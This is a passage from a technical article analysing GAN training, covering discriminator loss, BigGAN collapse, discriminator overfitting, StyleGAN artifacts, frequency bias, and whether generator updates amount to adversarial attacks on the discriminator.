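$$KL(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,JSD(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}),$$

where $JSD$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p_g/p_{\text{data}})$ over the generated outputs. It becomes very large when the generator produces things that the data almost never contain, but it hardly penalises missing kinds of data. An optimal discriminator therefore pushes hard against meaningless outputs and only weakly against mode dropping. The result is only a rough guide to practice, because the argument about thin sheets implies that the densities do not overlap.

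### Reading the scores and losses

The discriminator's loss for one real and one generated image is $-\log D(x) - \log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The table gives this loss and the generator's non-saturating loss for some illustrative scores.

| Situation | Score for real image | Score for generated image | Discriminator loss | Generator loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage rejected | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 |
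| Garbage accepted | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| Garbage scored above real images | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 0.11 |
| Ideal end state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

A discriminator loss near 0 means the discriminator accepts few meaningless outputs. A loss near 1.39 is ambiguous, because a discriminator that cannot tell photographs from static gives the same value as one paired with a perfect generator. A higher loss may mean that the discriminator is accepting meaningless outputs or that it is rejecting real images. Recording the loss on real and generated images separately shows which.

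Averages can also hide rare cases. If 99 outputs in a batch score 0.01 and one meaningless output scores 0.9, the generated half of the discriminator's loss is only 0.03, so finding that output requires the individual scores.

Arjovsky and Bottou describe a situation in which the discriminator's loss would barely change even if it widely accepted meaningless outputs. They propose adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs so that the real and generated distributions overlap and the gradient no longer vanishes. A problem arises if the discriminator trains on noisy images but the generator's updates use clean ones. The clean outputs occupy no volume in the space of possible images, so misjudging them does not affect the discriminator's loss, but the generator's loss depends only on them. They expect this to yield "lousy meaningless samples" with a low generator loss, though they base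 this prediction on a mathematical argument and did not test it in an experiment. They recommend adding noise in the generator's updates as well.

### BigGAN's collapse

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a family of large GANs that generate an image of a requested class. On ImageNet, these models reached record image quality and then collapsed, falling from their best quality to their worst within a few hundred training iterations. In one typical run, the collapse happened after 200,000 iterations.

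The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, then jumped sharply at the collapse. The loss was very low while the images were at their best, so the discriminator was rejecting pictures that people found convincing. The jump shows that it had stopped telling real images from generated ones, but not whether it was misjudging the real images, the generated ones, or both.

Brock and colleagues resumed training a model from checkpoints saved ten or twenty thousand iterations before it collapsed, with one part of the training changed. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

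BigGAN uses the hinge loss, which works with an unbounded raw score $s$ instead of a probability:

$$\max(0,\, 1 - s(x)) + \max(0,\, 1 + s(G(z)))$$

A frozen discriminator keeps giving real images the same scores, so the rise in loss must come almost entirely from the generated ones. A loss of 300 implies that their average raw score was close to 300, whereas a real image incurs no loss once its score reaches 1. Optimising the generator against the frozen discriminator therefore produced outputs that the discriminator accepted. Since the generator's images collapsed at the same time, this is strong evidence that a generator can exploit even a large, well-trained discriminator once it is frozen.

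Ordinary training does not freeze the discriminator, but other interventions suggest that a similar imbalance contributes to ordinary collapse. Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate caused immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's learning rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, although image quality then stayed flat or slowly declined. When the researchers froze the generator instead, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero.

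But a slow discriminator does not fully explain the collapse. Taking more discriminator steps for each generator step either had no effect or delayed collapse while badly impairing training. Some of the generator's weight matrices also grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Limiting this growth prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so the explosion looks more like a symptom than a cause.

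### Memorisation or arbitrary scores

The near-zero loss before collapse made Brock and colleagues suspect that the discriminator had memorised its training images. To test this, they measured how many real ImageNet images discriminators classified as real before collapse. The discriminators accepted over 98% of the training images but only 50–55% of the validation images, which they had never processed. Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator does memorise the training set, and consider this compatible with its role, which is to give the generator a useful signal and not necessarily to generalise.

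Pure memorisation does not fit the second figure well, though, because a discriminator that accepted only its training images would accept close to 0% of the validation images. The discriminator may instead have learned to separate the training images from the recent outputs, with more or less arbitrary scores for other images. New photographs could then fall on either side of the threshold. The two explanations can also be combined, since the discriminator may recognise training images by approximate features that about half of all new photographs share.

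The generator has more meaningless inputs to exploit if the discriminator's scores away from both sets are arbitrary than if it rejects everything except its training images. With arbitrary scores, some meaningless inputs will probably score highly, and generator updates could move towards them. The validation test used only real photographs, so it cannot show which case is true.

Brock and colleagues also suggest how memorisation might destabilise training. Under the hinge loss, a real image that already scores above 1 contributes no gradient. Once the discriminator has memorised the real images, only generated images still update it, and these updates push scores down. Eventually it rejects many real images too, which triggers a large correction. This would explain the sudden spikes they observed in the discriminator's weights.

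Their attempts to confirm the explanation had mixed results. Raising the margin from 1 to as much as 3, so that more real images contribute gradients, did not prevent collapse or reduce the spikes. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and makes memorisation harder, prevented collapse in one run, but that model's Inception score never exceeded 70, compared with about 99 for the standard model.

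BigGAN also stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations on a subset of JFT-300M containing 292 million images. With batches of 2,048, half a million discriminator updates would use each of those images about 3.5 times, compared with about 800 times for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. This is consistent with memorisation contributing to collapse, but JFT-300M is also far more varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. Measuring how many unseen JFT images those discriminators accept would test for memorisation more directly.

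### How overfitting on small datasets degrades outputs

Overfitting has a more visible effect when training images are scarce. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run began the same way, but FID eventually stopped improving and started to rise, sooner with fewer images. At first the discriminator gave real and generated images overlapping scores. The scores then drifted apart, and image quality began to fall at about the point where they no longer overlapped enough.

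The researchers also scored a validation set of real faces, and as overfitting set in, these scores became more like those of generated images. They measure the effect with

$$r_v = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{train}} - \bar{s}_{\text{new}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{train}} - \bar{s}_{\text{gen}}},$$

where the three quantities are the average raw scores of training images, validation images and generated images. If training images average 4, generated images average −4 and validation images average −2, then $r_v = 6/8 = 0.75$. A value of 0 means that new real images score like training images, and 1 means that they score like generated ones.

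This drift fits memorisation better than arbitrary scoring, because the validation images' scores move in a consistent direction. BigGAN's 50–55% validation accuracy might reflect a discriminator partway through the same process, but this is conjecture because the networks, losses and datasets differ.

The generated images degrade because the discriminator's feedback becomes poor. Karras and colleagues found that the gradients the generator received became very simplistic over time. The discriminator responded to only a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that were otherwise nonsensical. If the score depends almost entirely on hair texture, for example, an update can raise it by changing the hair while errors in the eyes or the outline of the face go uncorrected.

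The discriminator scores such images far below its training images but about as high as real faces it has never processed, so whether it accepts them depends on which real images are used for comparison. A test of whether a discriminator accepts meaningless images should therefore report both comparisons. An update also exploits the discriminator if it raises an image's score through a few features without making the image more realistic, even if the image never scores as high as a training image.

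Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation, randomly distorts every image, real or generated, before the discriminator scores it. The distortions, which include rotations, shifts and colour changes, make it harder for the discriminator to recognise individual training images. The generator's gradient passes through the distortions.

The generator could learn to produce distorted images, but the method avoids this as long as the distortions leave enough information about the original distribution. If every image is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, the discriminator cannot provide feedback about which way up a face should be. If some images are always left unrotated, upright faces become more common in the real batches, and the generator can match them only by producing upright faces. Karras and colleagues found that the generator was unlikely to learn the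 distortions when each was applied less than 80% of the time.

The method adjusts this probability during training, distorting images more often when $r_t$, the average sign of the discriminator's raw score on training images, exceeds 0.6. On MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks, FID fell from 57.26 to 18.22. FID is biased when there are few real images, but the kernel inception distance, which lacks this bias, also fell, from 0.0357 to 0.0024. With adaptive augmentation, training converged on every FFHQ subset, and the generator's gradients stayed much more detailed.

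The researchers kept the networks and loss function the same, so this result is good evidence that overfitting caused the degradation. Shrinking the discriminator, by contrast, generally harmed results and did not prevent overfitting. Augmentation does not always help, since every type they tested was harmful when the training set had 140,000 images, counting mirrored copies.

*Deceive D* (2021) also proposes making the discriminator less confident, by presenting some generated images to it as real. ANDA, a method covered in *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023), instead distorts real images until they are unrealistic and trains the discriminator to reject them. This addresses the acceptance of meaningless images more directly, because the discriminator learns to reject some of them before the generator produces them. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*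 (2025) still discusses adaptive augmentation as a way to reduce discriminator overfitting.

### Droplets and other defects that the generator cannot easily remove

Some defects remain even after successful training. Most images from StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, contain a small blob that resembles a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found traces of the blob inside the generator even when it was hard to spot in the final image. It first appears where the generator's feature maps reach 64 by 64 positions, is present in all later maps, and grows stronger at higher resolutions. Karras and colleagues called its persistence puzzling because the discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent flaw.

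They attribute the droplet to adaptive instance normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard mean and variance. This removes information about how strong the maps are relative to one another. The generator can get around this by creating a large spike at one point. Suppose a 64-by-64 map has ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1, and one position has a value of 640. The spike raises the map's standard deviation to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size. By changing the height of the spike, the generator can control the strength of the signal everywhere else.

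Two findings support this explanation. The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a rescaling of the network's weights. They also found that the rare images without a droplet, perhaps 0.1% of the total, were severely corrupted, which suggests that the generator had come to depend on the droplet.

*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports frequent droplets in a different image model that uses adaptive instance normalisation, and proposes restricting the normalisation's parameters. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributes StyleGAN's droplets to growing activations inside the network. But it notes that droplets do not appear in the earlier progressive GAN alone or in style transfer with adaptive instance normalisation, so the normalisation may cause them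 only in combination with other parts of the architecture.

The droplet's persistence therefore does not show that the discriminator accepts it. The discriminator may penalise every droplet, but removing one without redesigning the network ruins the image, which presumably raises the generator's loss more than the droplet does. Researchers could measure the penalty directly by painting over the droplet in finished images and comparing the discriminator's scores before and after. FID is of little use here, since it barely changed on FFHQ, from 4.40 to 4.39, when the droplets disappeared.

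Badly malformed images may persist for a similar reason. Karras and colleagues compared two cat generators with the same FID of 8.53, one of which produced recognisable cat shapes more often. Perceptual path length, which measures how much an image changes when the generator's internal code changes slightly, averaged 387 for the better generator and 924 for the worse one. Among the worse generator's images, those with high values also tended to be less coherent.

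The researchers suggest that the discriminator does penalise malformed cats, and that the generator's easiest response is to expand the range of codes that produce good images. This would squeeze the codes for bad images into small regions where the output changes rapidly. If so, the discriminator rejects the bad images that remain. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not report how the discriminator scored the malformed images.

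StyleGAN also misplaced details such as teeth, which could stay aligned with the camera when a generated face turned. Karras and colleagues attribute this to progressive growing, which trains the generator at low resolution first and adds higher resolutions later. Each resolution temporarily has to provide the finest detail in the image, and they believe this makes the generator tie details to fixed positions. A discriminator could detect misaligned teeth in one picture, but it scores pictures separately, so it cannot assess whether teeth move smoothly as a face turns. Both networks may therefore contribute to the defect.

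### High-frequency errors

Generated images often contain the wrong amount of very fine detail. A Fourier transform measures this by splitting an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and calculating the strength, or magnitude, of each. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe changes between neighbouring pixels. People may not notice errors at the highest frequencies, but a simple classifier can use them to identify generated images.

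Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and discriminator separately to see which causes these errors. To test the generator, they trained it without the discriminator to reproduce ten images from ten fixed random vectors, using a loss that compared the pixels directly. They used small photographs of faces as well as artificial images with equally strong peaks at a low and a high frequency.

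The result depended on how the generator enlarged its internal feature maps. With bilinear upsampling, which fills in new values by interpolation, the generator had difficulty producing the high-frequency peak throughout training. Inserting zeros between existing values let it learn both peaks at about the same speed, but left a checkerboard pattern at the highest frequency. The generator learned to remove the checkerboard when training included a loss that penalised errors in the frequency spectrum, so it can correct this defect if the training signal penalises it strongly enough.

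The discriminator test used no generator. The pixels of ten adjustable images were changed directly, using the discriminator's gradients, while the discriminator trained to tell these images from ten real ones. On the artificial data, the low-frequency and high-frequency peaks appeared at about the same rate, so the discriminator can detect high frequencies, but it struggled with frequencies of low magnitude. High frequencies are usually weak in natural photographs, which makes the discriminator seem insensitive to high frequencies in general.

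The discriminator's downsampling, which shrinks the image inside the network, also affected its feedback. Schwarz and colleagues used peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely the adjusted images matched the originals, with higher values meaning a closer match. On the face photographs, discriminators with downsampling reached 24.2 to 25.5 decibels, and a simpler network without it reached 28.1. In the generator test, which compared pixels directly, the best standard result was 42.4. Some of that difference arises because a discriminator has the harder task of judging whole images without comparing them pixel by pixel.

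The researchers then tested a possible remedy on complete GANs. They fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with a second discriminator that scored only the frequency spectrum, and trained a classifier to distinguish real from generated images by their high frequencies. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier did no better than chance.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy before | Classifier accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
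|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| AFHQ Dog | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| FFHQ | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The second discriminator reduced but did not eliminate the errors, and FID worsened on every dataset. The evaluation used only about 200 images per dataset, so the small improvement on FFHQ is uncertain. The ordinary discriminator's weak response explains part of the problem, since a more sensitive one helps. The generator's architecture also matters, because different upsampling methods produced different errors even with the second discriminator.

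In the frequency experiments, upsampling introduces errors that the discriminator penalises too weakly to remove. Nothing in the experiments indicates that these errors raise the score, whereas optimising BigGAN's generator against a frozen discriminator produced outputs with extremely high scores. A discriminator can therefore let a defect persist without rewarding the generator for it.

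## When a generator update amounts to an adversarial attack

Training a generator involves computing how the discriminator's score would change if each pixel of an output changed slightly. An attacker crafting an adversarial example against the same discriminator computes the same gradient. The attacker uses it to edit the pixels directly, whereas the training algorithm uses it to update the generator's weights, which changes the pixels indirectly. Whether an update amounts to an attack depends on how closely the resulting pixel changes match the ones the attacker would make.

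### Odena's question

Odena considers a fixed discriminator that correctly rejects an output $G(z)$ but would accept $G(z) + p$, where $p$ is a small perturbation. The worry is that a single gradient update produces a new generator $G'$ with

$$G'(z) = G(z) + p.$$

Odena calls this an "accidental attack", because nobody set out to find $p$. Deliberate attacks on generative models can work, but Odena gives three reasons to think that accidental ones are less likely:

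1. The generator takes only one step before the discriminator changes, while attacks usually run for tens of iterations.
2. Every step uses a different batch of random vectors $z$.
3. The optimisation changes the generator's parameters and not the pixels.

Odena concludes that none of these decisively rules out accidental attacks.

A small change that makes the discriminator accept an output is an attack only if it leaves the output no closer to the data. Ordinary classifiers don't need this condition, because a photograph of a lion still shows a lion after an invisible change, so if the label changes, the new label is wrong. The correct discriminator score for an image depends on how often the data and the generator produce it, so even a small change can alter that score. If $p$ removes the last flaw from a nearly perfect face, for example, the score should rise.

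### From a change in weights to a change in pixels

The effect of one update on an output follows from the chain rule, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, show. Let $L$ be the generator's loss, $\theta$ its weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of $G(z)$, and let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel and one column per weight that records how much each pixel responds to each weight. The gradient with respect to the weights is $J^\top \nabla L$, so gradient descent gives

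$$\theta' = \theta - \eta J^\top \nabla L.$$

For a small step, the output changes by approximately $J(\theta' - \theta)$, and therefore

$$G'(z) \approx G(z) - \eta\, J J^\top \nabla L.$$

An attacker would use $\nabla L$ without the factor $JJ^\top$. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method would subtract $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)$, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues regard the updated outputs as adversarial examples for the current discriminator because $\eta$ is usually small. This goes a little too far, since a small step along the gradient may also really improve the outputs.

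The factor $JJ^\top$ filters the gradient by splitting it into perpendicular pixel patterns and multiplying the component along each pattern by $\sigma_i^2$. This factor is large if small weight changes can produce the pattern and zero if no weight change can. Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 along a visible improvement and 3 along a noise pattern. An attacker who follows the gradient directly gets $3^2/(1^2+3^2) = 90\%$ of the gain from the noise. If the generator's $\sigma^2$ is 1 for the improvement and 0.01 for the noise, the noise contributes only $0.09/1.09$, or about 8%, of the gain.

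The filter cannot turn the update against the attacker's direction. To first order, the loss changes by

$$-\eta\, \nabla L^\top J J^\top \nabla L = -\eta\, \|J^\top \nabla L\|^2,$$

which is never positive. Whatever part of the gradient survives still raises the score, and noise that the filter weakens can build up over many steps. If the discriminator stopped changing in the example above, the visible improvement would eventually be complete, leaving the noise as the main way to lower the loss further.

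The generator's architecture largely determines which patterns an update can add to its images. Suppose the last layer computes each colour channel by applying 3-by-3 filters to 64 feature maps. Changing that layer's weights can add only combinations of 576 patterns to a channel, namely nine shifted copies of each feature map. A 32-by-32 channel has 1,024 pixels, so this layer alone cannot produce most patterns of static. Earlier layers add further patterns, but generators with bilinear upsampling were slow to learn high frequencies in experiments by Schwarz and colleagues, which suggests that some patterns remain hard to produce. Visualisations by Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary discriminator's gradients look like noise, so a generator with bilinear upsampling may filter out much of an attack. A generator that upsamples by inserting zeros would probably filter out less.

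A short $z$ does not provide the same protection. It confines the outputs to a thin region, but a weight update moves that region and can push it in any direction that $J$ allows. Restrictions on weight updates that block some attacks can also block useful corrections.

### A linear discriminator with 3,072 inputs

A linear discriminator shows how much the filter can matter. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose the discriminator multiplies each value by a weight of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ and adds the results to get its raw score, or logit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each may change by $1/255$, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

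If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to

$$3072 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 6.0.$$

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. The average change in the logit is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.11.$$

Now suppose the generator can change the image only within a random subspace of 100 dimensions, but by the same Euclidean length as before. The projection of the weight vector onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace typically has a fraction $\sqrt{k/3072}$ of the vector's length. For $k = 100$ this is about 0.18, so the best available change moves the logit by about $0.18 \times 6.0 \approx 1.1$. The table shows the result for an output with a logit of $-4$ (a score of 0.018).

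| Change to the image | Change in logit | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the weights | +6.0 | 0.88 |
| Random signs | about ±0.11 | 0.016 to 0.020 |
| Best change in a random 100-dimensional subspace | +1.1 | 0.05 |

Only the aligned change gets the output accepted. Raising this output's score to one half in a single step would require a subspace of about 1,350 dimensions. But four steps in the same direction within the 100-dimensional subspace also raise the logit above zero, with a typical pixel change of still only $4/255$. The filter delays this attack but doesn't prevent it, so the attack's success depends heavily on how quickly the discriminator responds.

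Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and aligned changes when they trained digit classifiers. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same maximum size per pixel still misclassified 86.2%. A random change has almost no component along the adversarial direction, so training on it does little to make the network resist changes in that direction.

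The example makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the changes a generator can make form a random subspace. In a trained generator, they depend on its architecture and its earlier training against the discriminator, so they could align with the discriminator's weights much better or much worse than chance. The second is that the discriminator is linear, which real discriminators are not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested classifiers and found that their response bends significantly more often along the fast gradient sign direction than along random directions. According to the paper, this contradicts the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Attacks based on that explanation still work very well, so the gradient is still useful for choosing a direction, but the slope at one image may not predict how much a full step changes the discriminator's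 output.

### One step, and then a different discriminator

A single step can be enough for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one fast gradient sign step caused a convolutional classifier to misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The step changed each input value by 0.1, where the data had a standard deviation of about 0.5. They chose that step size, whereas the size of a generator's step depends on the learning rate and on $J$. The number of steps matters less than how far the output moves in a direction to which the discriminator is sensitive.

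Very small changes to an image can fool an ordinary GAN discriminator. When Liu and colleagues changed the pixels of real images by at most $1/255$, one discriminator's accuracy on them fell from 98% to 50%. This attack made the discriminator reject real images, whereas a generator is trained to make it accept generated ones.

The discriminator's next update may not fix the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit classifiers from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The ensemble misclassified 87.9% of adversarial examples crafted against only one of its members. Two versions of a discriminator one update apart are presumably much more alike than twelve separately trained networks, so a direction that works against one version will often work against the next. An attack could then accumulate over several updates, as in the four-step example.

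But the discriminator's update targets these same outputs. As Liu and colleagues point out, ordinary GAN training is a kind of adversarial training on generated images, because it feeds the updated outputs back to the discriminator as generated examples. In the classifier experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on constantly refreshed adversarial digits reduced the error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Adversarial training can therefore remove many weaknesses and still leave some. In a GAN, the outcome depends on whether the discriminator learns to reject a pattern faster than the generator's steps build it up.

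### Fresh random vectors and shared patterns

The derivation of $JJ^\top$ considers only one output in the batch. The full update averages gradients across the batch, weighted by the kernel $K(z, z_j) = J(z)\, J(z_j)^\top$, and this same average also spreads a collapse across $z$. In a batch of 64, each output's own gradient has a weight of only 1/64. If every output needs a different perturbation to fool the discriminator, the 64 contributions largely interfere. The next batch contains different vectors, so Liu and colleagues expect its outputs to be weaker attacks than the ones the generator was just optimised for.

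This protection disappears if the same perturbation works for many outputs. The pixel gradients of a linear discriminator all point in the same direction, so the contributions in the batch can reinforce one another, and the resulting change also raises the score for new vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding a single pattern to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other raised the error rate to 99%. They conclude that perturbations carry over between images because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact image it is added to.

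Drawing fresh vectors therefore makes a perturbation tailored to one image an unlikely attack, because averaging over the batch dilutes it and the image may never occur again. A faint texture that raises the score of almost every output is much more likely. A convolutional generator can also produce such a texture relatively easily, since it applies the same filters everywhere in an image and for every $z$.

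Liu and colleagues note that the discriminator can train on unlimited generated images but only a limited number of real ones, so they expect it to be less vulnerable around generated images than around real ones. Only measurement can settle how often generators produce adversarial outputs in practice.

### When the discriminator relies on invisible errors

The discriminator can also exploit tiny errors by the generator. *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2020) argues that it can always do so unless something limits how sharply its score changes between similar images. A training set contains finitely many images, and a generator almost never reproduces one exactly. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore score the training images highly and everything else near zero, including outputs that a person could not tell from real images. Even with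 unlimited data, it could exploit the slightest mismatch between the real and generated distributions.

The usual remedy is a gradient penalty, which needs a measure of how similar two images are. Most penalties use the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which corresponds poorly to what people perceive. Schäfer and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of images. The pair with the largest Euclidean distance differs only by a tiny warp.

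Their experiment on MNIST also shows what happens when the generator responds. They trained a GAN until it produced good digits, then froze the generator and continued to train the discriminator, whose loss fell rapidly to near zero. Next they froze this over-trained discriminator and trained the generator against it. Within a few iterations the discriminator's loss rose sharply, while it rose only slowly when the generator trained against the discriminator from before the extra training. The discriminator that rejected outputs most reliably was thus also the easier one to beat. (Over-training with competitive gradient descent, in which each network's step anticipates the other's, did not create this weakness.)

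The linear example helps explain why. Suppose real and generated images differ on average by $1/255$ per pixel, in a pattern aligned with the discriminator's weights, and that this gives real images a logit of, say, 3 and generated ones a logit of $-3$. Adding the same difference to a generated image raises its logit from $-3$ to 3, so the discriminator accepts it as real even though nobody can see the change.

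If such a change removes exactly this difference, the generator's outputs become more like the data, and the higher score is correct. The generator begins to exploit the discriminator if it continues past that point. Applying the same change twice gives a logit of 9, well above that of real images, although the outputs now differ from the data by as much as before, in the opposite direction. If the discriminator has learned the peculiarities of individual training images, following its gradient may lead the generator towards memorised samples. The discriminator loss could rise in any of these cases, as it did on MNIST.

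A steep discriminator can also slow the generator's learning. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, consider an update that raises an output's score from about 0 to about 1. If $L_D$ and $L_G$ are the largest rates at which the discriminator's score and the generator's output can change, then

$$\|\theta' - \theta\| \gtrsim \frac{1}{L_D L_G}.$$

With $L_G = 10$, the smallest possible weight change is 0.01 for a discriminator with $L_D = 10$ but 0.0001 for one with $L_D = 1000$. Liu and Hsieh infer that a generator facing a steep discriminator learns slowly because it needs to move only slightly to fool it, and that the generator can easily find a new adversarial pattern once the discriminator rejects the old one. The inequality gives only the minimum movement, so a tiny update could be enough, but gradient descent won't necessarily find it.

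Schäfer and colleagues suggest that GANs can learn visible features, even if invisible errors are always available, because discriminators learn to detect conspicuous flaws sooner than subtle ones. To test this, they stopped CIFAR-10 generators at different stages of training and trained a new discriminator against each. All the discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception scores. If the suggestion is right, training both networks together would keep the discriminator at a stage where its feedback mostly concerns visible flaws. Over-training the discriminator would make accidental attacks more likely, even though its accuracy improves. The evidence is a correlation, and they present the idea as a hypothesis.

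### Why a collapsed, meaningless output is closer to a fooling input

Odena's question concerns a single small step. In a complete collapse onto a meaningless pattern, the final output may be thousands of steps away from anything that looked like the data. An adversarial attacker starts from a correctly judged image and keeps the change small, but the generator's loss contains neither a fixed starting image nor a limit on the change. The learning rate keeps each step small, but a pixel that brightens by $1/255$ at every step still goes from black to white in 255 steps, and BigGAN's collapses took place within a few hundred iterations.

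An adversarial example is a small perturbation of an original input, but it is unclear what the original of a collapsed output would be. The output for the same $z$ just before the last update is likely to be almost the same meaningless pattern. An output from before the collapse may be a recognisable image, but the change from it is far too large to be a small perturbation. A meaningless output that the discriminator accepts is therefore a fooling input, not an adversarial example.

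Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference between adversarial examples and fooling inputs by how a classifier divides the space of images into regions. The region for a class can be much larger than the part that contains training images. An adversarial example is close to a natural image but just across a boundary, while a fooling input can lie deep inside a region, far from both the boundary and the data. Goodfellow and colleagues use the older term "rubbish class" for fooling inputs. In their Gaussian noise test, even a linear digit classifier gave some digit a probability above one half for 59.8% of the samples. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, never did so.

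Early experiments on fooling inputs suggest that optimising parameters instead of pixels may not protect the discriminator. Nguyen and colleagues tried one search that mutated individual pixels and another that mutated the structure and weights of a small network, which takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The second search resembles GAN training, which searches over the generator's weights, and it was more successful against AlexNet. Restricting a search to what a network can produce may even make fooling easier if the network readily produces patterns to which the classifier responds. The comparison is not exact, since each small network had to produce only one image, while a generator uses the same weights for every $z$.

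Mutating networks produced regular shapes and repeated motifs, whereas mutating pixels produced static. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this structure came from the search method and that classifiers do not require it. They fooled a classifier without it by taking a single gradient step from random noise, which succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If they are right, the appearance of a GAN's meaningless outputs reflects the generator's architecture at least as much as the discriminator's weaknesses, since a checkerboard or a smooth swirl could exploit the same weakness.

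Repetition within an image can raise its score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated motif from their evolved images, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly. They take this to mean that the network responds more to parts and textures than to the overall arrangement of an object. A discriminator with the same tendency could give a high score to an image made of repeated patches of convincing fur, which is a separate problem from mode collapse.

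The evolved images were nevertheless varied. Different runs often found different patterns for the same class, which suggests that a network has many weaknesses. The search algorithm kept the best image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which preserved many solutions. GAN training has no such mechanism, so a generator could collapse onto a single fooling pattern even if the discriminator would accept many others.

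The pattern is less likely to survive the discriminator's next updates if it is specific to one version of the network. Nguyen and colleagues tested how specific such patterns are to one classifier by comparing pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Evolved images | ImageNet networks | MNIST networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks gave the same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
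| Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence | 6.1% | 27.3% |

When both networks gave an image the same label, the one it had evolved against was nearly always more confident. Some fooling patterns therefore exploit features that separately trained networks share, while others depend on one particular network. The network-specific patterns would probably lose their high scores quickly as a discriminator continues to train.

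Unlike these pairs of networks, a discriminator also learns from the generator's failures. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier on fooling images, it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. People had bred those pictures using the same kind of small network that produced the fooling images, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognise how an image was made as well as whether it was meaningless. A discriminator may likewise learn the traces that its generator's architecture leaves in every output. It could then reject a new fooling pattern the first time it appears, but it would also reject good images with the same traces.

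## Experiments on whether generators find adversarial examples

The most direct experiment would score a collapsed generator's outputs twice, once with the discriminator from the same point in training and once with a discriminator that was not used to train that generator. High scores from the first and low scores from the second would be good evidence of exploitation. Most published experiments are easier to run. The researchers either attack the discriminator themselves or freeze a network and train a generator against it.

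### How easily a discriminator can be fooled

Liu and colleagues made a discriminator reject half of all real images by changing each pixel value by at most $1/255$. They also plotted the gradients of a standard DCGAN discriminator at photographs from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. To make any pattern visible, they cut off extreme values and averaged the absolute values over the three colour channels. The plots showed grainy noise with no trace of a face. After the discriminator received extra training on attacked real images, its gradients showed features such as the outline of the face.

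Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard gradient contains a lot of uninformative noise, which misleads the generator. The plots do not establish this. Some errors in generated images are fine-grained, such as the checkerboard patterns left by upsampling, and a gradient that corrected them would also look noisy. The plotted gradients were also taken at real photographs, whereas a generator learns from gradients at its own outputs, and only from the part that corresponds to image changes its weights can produce.

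A control experiment gives firmer evidence that the discriminator's weakness lies in particular directions. Training on attacked real images improved FID, but replacing the attack with Gaussian noise made FID slightly worse than without any extra training. Attacking generated images as well improved FID by only about another 1%, so any remaining weakness around the generator's outputs may matter less.

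The discriminator's vulnerability to adversarial examples cannot alone explain collapse, because discriminators in working GANs are vulnerable too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that standard GANs still produce meaningful images instead of adversarial noise, and they attribute this to the discriminator's constant training on varied generated images.

### Pairs of similar outputs with opposite scores

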